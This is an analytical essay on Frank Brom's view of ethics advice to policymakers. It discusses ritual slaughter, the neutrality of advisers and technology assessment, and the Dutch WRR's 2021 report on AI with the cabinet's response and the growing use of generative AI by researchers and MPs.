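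An adviser on Ouwehand's bill could explicate, engage and orient without telling members of parliament how to vote. Explicating would involve finding out what veterinarians have learned about pain after the cut and which communities the bill affects. Engaging might show that some opponents accept the findings about pain but deny that the state has authority over a rite. It could also show which restrictions they would tolerate. In orienting, the adviser might ask whether the debate treats Jewish and Muslim citizens as equals whose reasons deserve an answer.

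The last activity depends on what Brom calls a democratic ethos. In *Preserving democratic public reasoning*, Brom argues that a stable democracy needs more than a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps as long as it suits them. The covenant on slaughter may be only such a truce, and the new bill suggests that at least one party never considered the matter settled. With a democratic ethos, citizens live together "through, rather than despite, their deepest differences". They share a public morality that changes as they debate it and is guided by equality, human dignity and the rule of law. Even these ideals remain open to reinterpretation.

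Someone who believes that animals have rights could object that this is a strange basis for animal policy. Two of the three ideals concern the standing of human beings, and animals can't take part in public reasoning. If an ethicist puts democracy first, the animals in a slaughterhouse, who have the most at stake, depend on people choosing to speak for them. Brom can reply that this is why a democracy needs ethics advocates, who bring in perspectives that common morality overlooks, and that citizens may reinterpret ideals such as equality. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the protection of animals' interests depend on how many people an advocate persuades.

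### Truth or consequences

Brom expects ethicists to help policymakers while remaining philosophers. After working for a presidential commission on medical ethics, which ran from 1978 to 1983, the American philosopher Dan Brock doubted that they could do both. In a 1987 paper he described a deep conflict between the aims of scholars, who seek the truth whatever the consequences, and those of policymakers, who must consider the consequences first.

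In his main example, which Mitchell and colleagues retell, Brock was helping with a report on withdrawing life support. Many commissioners believed that killing is much worse than letting someone die, and that withdrawing treatment only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that withdrawal is sometimes permissible but thought their reason was unsound. If he convinced them of this, they might keep their view of killing and conclude that withdrawal was wrong too, and patients would suffer as a result. Brock thought that a responsible adviser has to put consequences first in such cases, but that this involves manipulating colleagues and playing "fast and loose with the truth". He concluded that philosophers should enter policy only for limited periods.

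The philosopher Frances Kamm gave the opposite answer. She held that a philosopher on a commission is mainly an educator, who owes the commissioners the truth about their arguments even if worse policy results. Mitchell and colleagues take a middle course. They suggest that the philosopher should count the quality of public reasoning among the consequences that matter, and criticise from within a process that rewards manipulation. They call this an "insider-outsider" role. Brock later seems to have seen less of a gulf between ethics commissions and moral philosophers, writing that the differences in their reasoning are "relatively superficial".

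Brom's approach fits this reply well. If the purpose of ethics advice is to strengthen public reasoning, an adviser who lets a bad argument pass to get a good result has failed at the job. But redefining the adviser's purpose doesn't help the patients in Brock's example, who could still be worse off. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such dilemmas occur but regard them as exceptional. They also rely on a distinction by Jonathan Wolff, who thinks philosophers must be pragmatic when a decision is imminent but can try to change people's values over a longer period. Once the report was finished, Brock could perhaps have told the commissioners what he thought about killing and letting die.

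Their article also contains a warning that applies to tools like Brom's roadmap, which they don't discuss. Health workers and journal editors often ask them for checklists, and they mostly refuse because a checklist suggests that ethics is a fixed series of steps. But they concede that busy people may have no time for anything more open-ended, and that advice nobody can follow may be wrong, so they accept some simple tools, with caveats. Brom's criticism of the matrix suggests that he sees the danger, but a ministry with a deadline could still treat his guiding questions as a form to fill in.

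### Can someone who interprets be fair?

Brom acknowledges that facilitation is "interpretive rather than neutral". Critics could therefore complain that a facilitator is a stealth advocate. Whoever draws up the matrix decides which groups get a row, and whoever describes the debate on slaughter has to choose between "rite" and "torture" or find a third word. Grundmann makes a similar point against Pielke's honest broker. He writes that brokers select options and suggest courses of action, so it is misleading to imply that they could be independent of the decision they have been asked to take part in.

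One response is to limit the adviser's role more strictly. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) defends "convergent evaluation", in which philosophers lay out the moral positions, show by valid arguments which policy each supports, and indicate their strengths and weaknesses, without giving their own view a special role. Such advice is easier to check than an interpretation, because a critic can test whether an argument is valid. But the philosopher must still choose which positions to include and judge how strong they are.

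Another response is to give up the idea of impartiality. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some interests and values, but uses analysis to help solve common problems instead of narrowing the public's choice. Brom's facilitator could accept most of this and still aim at fairness, because an adviser can have a standpoint and still be fair. In a fair account of the slaughter debate, a rabbi and an animal rights campaigner would each recognise their own position, and an adviser can check this by showing them the draft.

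That test works for positions that have someone to speak for them, but the adviser still influences which issues get this treatment. Cathrine Holst notes the general problem that democracies depend on experts who may be biased or mistaken, and that giving experts extra political power is in tension with democratic norms. A fair facilitator is therefore not enough, and a government would do well to consult more than one.

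### Does opposing populism take a side?

Brom describes populism as a threat to the ethos that ethics advice depends on. A populist voter could object that this description settles a political dispute by definition. Such voters often think they are defending democracy against an elite that doesn't listen, and a government-paid professor who calls them a threat to public reasoning will seem to confirm this.

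American bioethicists have had a similar argument. BioEdge's *Bioethics in the age of Trump* reports that the rise of "authoritarian populism" has caused tensions in the field, and that Mildred Solomon and Bruce Jennings called on their colleagues to champion a more communitarian politics and resist trends that threaten constitutional democracy. Solomon and Jennings ask for more than Brom does, because communitarian politics is one political programme among several.

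Brom's best defence is that he objects to a way of conducting politics, not to particular policies. A party can demand a ban on ritual slaughter, or much lower immigration, and still give reasons and treat its opponents as fellow citizens. Its demands then belong in the debate, and a facilitator should treat them with the same care as any others. Brom opposes antagonism, in which moral positions become identities and opponents become enemies. Agonistic democrats can oppose that too, although they expect less agreement than he does. Parties that nobody calls populist can also be antagonistic, and an ethicist who notices it only on one side will deserve the voter's suspicion.

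The defence doesn't make Brom neutral, and he doesn't need to be. Equality, human dignity and the rule of law are moral commitments, and they put orientational ethics at odds from the start with anyone who rejects equal citizenship for Muslims. The practical difficulty is keeping people in the conversation who accept equal citizenship but distrust the institutions that claim to uphold it. They are among the citizens Brom most needs to include, and the word "populism" may be enough to make them leave.

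## How does this bear on advice about AI and other fast-moving technologies?

Brom has published very little on AI, and PhilPeople's list of his work has no title on the subject. His 2019 article on the humanities mentions AI briefly, alongside human enhancement and virtual reality, as part of a technological age in which "being human" is at risk and needs academic attention. He wrote more about biotechnology and about how to assess a technology that is still changing. The WRR published a long report on AI while he was its secretary, so readers can easily mistake the council's views for his.

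### Debate after the hype

Synthetic biology, which aims to design biological systems, or "living machines", revived the debate over biotechnology. Mampuys and Brom (2010) observed in *The quiet before the storm* that public debate follows the hype cycle, in which expectations of a new technology rise quickly and then give way to disappointment. High expectations also bring controversy, so people argue most when the technology is most visible.

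In 2010 Mampuys and Brom thought the hype about synthetic biology was near its peak, while governments were only beginning to ask whether their existing rules needed changing. They therefore expected the essential decisions to come after most of the public had stopped paying attention. They concluded that technology assessors should help people debate the social and ethical questions when media interest declines.

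Brom seems to have tried this himself. Utrecht University's list of his activities includes a political café on synthetic biology that he organised in April 2013. By then there was already plenty of written advice. *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands* cites a count of 39 English-language reports between 2004 and 2011, which raised much the same questions about safety, intellectual property, the moral limits to "creating life" and public involvement. Academics and advisory committees had posed these questions, but the article argues that the questions need political answers.

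AI fits the pattern less well. It has had its own cycles, with three waves of enthusiasm and two "winters" of disappointment since 1956, according to a graphic summary of the WRR's report by Prins and colleagues. But since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, new products have kept AI in the news while governments were making their rules. An adviser who waits for attention to fall may wait a long time, and a new product may change the question in the meantime.

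### Whose values does technology assessment serve?

Keeping a public debate alive is partly political work, which the first technology assessors did not aim to do. In the 1970s they were supposed to give policymakers neutral advice about a technology's harmful effects. Programmes in Denmark and the Netherlands later brought in citizens and other affected groups. Rinie van Est and Brom called technology assessment an "analytic and democratic practice" in the title of a 2012 encyclopaedia article. Brom used a similar title for a talk at the US Government Accountability Office that April, adding the words "trustworthy & controversial".

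His 2013 talks show that he also applied this interest to digital technology. In March he spoke in Prague about "the precoded web and the way it shapes our behaviour". The title suggests an early interest in how software steers people, but his argument is hard to recover because the proceedings edited by Michalek, Hebáková and colleagues (2014), *Technology Assessment and Policy Areas of Great Transitions*, contain no paper by him. In November he spoke in Rotterdam on the ethics of learning analytics, the use of data about students to follow and predict how they learn. This topic raises an analytic question about whether the predictions are accurate, and a democratic one about whether parents and teachers want schools to make them at all.

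In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) argue that technology assessors often fail to acknowledge the values in their own work. Assessors assume that more viewpoints lead to better decisions, yet they choose who takes part and how the discussion runs. They invite citizens to talk about values but seldom to question how the experts selected the facts. Technology developers dismiss some worries, such as whether food is "natural", as too vague to matter. Assessors also tend to ask whether people will accept a technology instead of whether it is acceptable. The same happened in the dispute over chlorine-washed chicken.

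Lucivero and colleagues want assessors to keep their values and to show how participants negotiate the terms of a discussion, open its rules to debate, and examine their own ideal of a good decision. They leave open whether an assessor should then recommend one position or only set out several.

In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte make a more political criticism. Citing van Est and Brom, they write that practitioners often trace their methods to Jürgen Habermas and Benjamin Barber, who put reasoned discussion and citizen participation at the centre of democracy. They think this approach has reached an impasse. Few citizens accept an invitation to take part, politicians are quick to ignore the results, and most parliamentary assessment offices have switched to faster and cheaper formats. Delvenne and Parotte suggest learning from agonistic theorists such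 as Chantal Mouffe.

Armin Grunwald, who heads the technology assessment office at the German parliament, is the best-known defender of the practice in this dispute. He holds that assessors should be independent and not favor particular value positions, but he doesn't claim that they are outside politics. In an interview that Delvenne and Parotte quote, he said that technology assessment is "obliged to democracy", specifically to deliberative democracy. He thinks that when democracy comes under pressure, assessors must become issue advocates for it, in Pielke's sense.

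This is close to what Brom later wrote about ethicists. It answers the charge that assessors pretend to have no values, but not the complaint about who selects the participants and the facts. In practice, an office that advocates deliberative democracy may also one day have to do so against the wishes of its own board. Delvenne and Parotte report that far-right politicians have joined the boards of several assessment offices, though so far they are in a minority and mostly silent about technology.

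### What the WRR told the government about AI

The WRR took on a similar task when the cabinet asked it how AI affects public values. The project team interviewed more than 170 people, including tax officials, police, privacy campaigners, van Est, and people at Microsoft and Google Brain. *Mission AI* (2023), the English edition of the report by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, adapts the text for foreign readers but does not update it. Brom and Prins edit the book series in which it appears.

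The report's main idea is that AI is a system technology, like the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Such a technology is used everywhere, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things that make it useful. Electricity, for instance, changed households only once they had wiring and appliances. Because nobody can know all the effects of such a technology in advance, the WRR wants governments to prepare for a long process instead of solving one problem at a time. It derives five tasks from the history of earlier system technologies. The table lists them alongside the cabinet's response, taken from its letter (2022) and the annex to that letter.

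| Task | What the WRR proposed | How the cabinet responded |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification: replacing myths about AI with understanding | Teach the public about AI, starting with registers of the algorithms in use | Agreed, and promised to make a register compulsory for government bodies |
| Contextualisation: making AI work in practice | Choose the fields in which the Netherlands wants to develop AI; train and certify the people who work with it | Declined to choose fields; agreed that the interaction between people and machines needs attention |
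| Engagement: involving more than companies and governments | Strengthen civil society organisations; let users and affected people report back to developers | Agreed, and pointed largely to existing partnerships |
| Regulation: making rules that last | Draw up a broad legislative agenda covering surveillance, data collection and concentrated power | Expected most rules to come from the European Union |
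| Positioning: finding a place internationally | Practise "AI diplomacy", above all within the EU; defend the country against information warfare | Pointed to cooperation with EU partners and like-minded countries |

According to the IT magazine Computable, the WRR also proposed a coordination centre to supply the government with knowledge and a standing meeting where ministers would discuss AI in their own policy areas. In its letter, the cabinet agrees that no single ministry can handle AI and mentions the new post of state secretary for digitalisation, but it does not announce a coordination centre. It also promises an algorithm supervisor in 2023, a larger budget for the data protection authority, and 2 million euros a year until 2026 for the public's digital skills.

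The cabinet accepted the term "system technology" without reservation, but this required little of it. Its refusal to choose fields is more revealing. The WRR had argued that AI affects the whole of society, and the cabinet cited this breadth as its reason for supporting knowledge that many sectors could use. Both positions are reasonable. Brom also leaves questions like which sector should get public money first to politicians, so the refusal doesn't show that the advice failed.

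### Four years from question to answer

The cabinet requested the advice on 11 June 2018, and the WRR published its report on 11 November 2021. The economic affairs minister, Blok (2021), sent it to parliament on 8 December and left the reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's size, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations. He thought the reply might come before the summer of 2022, but it came on 7 October, almost eleven months after publication and more than four years after the request.

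OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. The cabinet had just answered a report on AI when millions of people began using a kind of AI that few of them had tried before. The English edition of the 2021 analysis came out after that.

The WRR took the first three years and five months of this, and the change of cabinet probably explains much of the rest. The Advisory Council on International Affairs, or AIV (2025), took a shorter route. It issued a 30-page letter of advice on AI and foreign policy on 17 June 2025, and the cabinet (2025) answered on 12 December, within six months. This comparison favours the AIV, because its subject was narrower and the WRR's Dutch report runs to 512 pages. Still, a council could publish short letters on urgent points while it works on a long report. The WRR already has policy briefs and working papers that could serve this purpose.

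Faster advice doesn't guarantee that politicians will debate it. Four MPs attended when a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, discussed the cabinet's reply with two members of the government. Specialist committees are small, so this is weak evidence about MPs' interest, but it resembles what Mampuys and Brom described, with policy work going on more quietly than the public argument.

### How the report compares with Brom's account

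Brom didn't write the report, so any match between it and his account of advice is an inference. The clearest match is the use of history. The WRR looked at how societies had absorbed electricity and engines before saying what a government should do about AI, and Brom wants humanities scholars to bring this kind of background to science advice. Engagement also has much in common with the democratic half of technology assessment.

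The WRR's "contextualisation" has little in common with Brom's "recontextualising". The WRR uses its term for the technical and social surroundings that AI needs to work, such as suitable data and trained staff. Brom's term means going back to the concern that prompted a question. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will return to intensive care. Contextualising in the WRR's sense means getting the software to work on the ward, while recontextualising might reveal that the nurses' real worry is that the hospital discharges patients too early because it lacks beds.

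The report fits Brom's account least well in taking for granted that AI will be embedded in society, which is the purpose of its five tasks. Sheikh and colleagues do cover resistance in the chapter on engagement, but someone who wants less AI has to argue within a plan for introducing it. Lucivero and colleagues raise this issue when they distinguish acceptance from acceptability. An ethicist working with Brom's questions would probably have asked earlier which uses citizens could tolerate.

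### What has aged since 2021

The WRR's advice on demystification has held up worst. In the cabinet's summary, the WRR warned about two kinds of myth: unjustified fears and doomsday scenarios, and inflated expectations. The warning about inflated expectations was useful, and the cabinet could have applied it to its own letter, which repeats a McKinsey estimate that AI could contribute to economic growth of up to 1.4 per cent of GDP a year.

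The Rathenau Instituut's *Generatieve AI* (2023) reported that some experts think computers will become powerful enough to threaten human survival, while others find this exaggerated or worry more about prejudice and incorrect output. Experts who disagree about a danger are not spreading a myth, and an adviser who treats the whole subject as one closes two questions too early. In Brom's terms, the first question is about a limit, because nobody yet knows how capable and controllable these systems will become. The second is about a bound, because technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk a society should run for the benefits.

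Brom's own approach to public feeling would have helped here. He wrote in his blog post on the humanities that advisers need to understand the "hopes and fears" around an issue as well as the facts. Demystification, which the English edition also describes as a move from fiction to facts, starts instead by correcting those fears. Correction is sometimes right, since people do believe false things about AI. But a person who fears losing control of a technology may be judging companies and governments, and a course on how algorithms work won't address that judgement.

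The advice on positioning and concentrated power has lasted better. In 2021 the WRR urged the government to think about the country's international position and to use legislation against concentrations of power. Four years later the cabinet wrote that the world was on the eve of a technological revolution and described AI as the stage of a geopolitical power struggle. The cabinet accepted the WRR's advice to learn from small projects before expanding them. Such recommendations suit a fast-moving technology because they remain usable when forecasts of what AI will be able to do turn out wrong.

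### Who writes the advice?

AI can draft a report about itself, which no earlier system technology could do. The WRR's procedures seem to presuppose that people do the writing, but advisers can no longer take this for granted. The RKI-directeurenoverleg's *Kader verantwoord gebruik generatieve AI RKIs* (2025), a framework that the directors of the government's knowledge institutes adopted in May 2025, describes great opportunities for generative AI in research. It also lists AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, among visions of the future, but they were in ordinary use eighteen months later.

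Monterie (2026) reports in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* that the Rathenau Instituut found Dutch experts sharply divided over the role generative AI should play in science. The institute urged those involved to make choices together and quickly.

The politicians who receive the advice also use AI. In *Onze democratie verdient meer dan AI-prompts*, Lammerts van Bueren cites an investigation by Investico and De Groene Amsterdammer, which found that 68 members of parliament had used AI for their parliamentary contributions. He considers this inherently bad for democracy, partly because politicians don't understand the algorithms that shape the text. Senator Daan Roovers objected when the education minister dismissed the matter as a "boomer discussion", and asked for a fundamental study of what AI means for democracy.

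Politicians have always read out speeches written by other people, but a speechwriter works for one politician and can explain why an argument is there. If many members ask the same few models the same question, they may bring similar arguments to a debate that is supposed to reflect their voters' differences. Brom's ethics advice depends on citizens and politicians giving each other reasons, so this should matter more to him than whether the prose is original.

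Brom warned at Petten that meaning gets lost when advisers translate findings into advice. Using an AI model to summarise the research adds another translation. A careful researcher can check the summary against the sources. But a WRR project group also has to explain to the council why it rejects a reviewer's comment, and a researcher who let a model choose the argument may be unable to do so.
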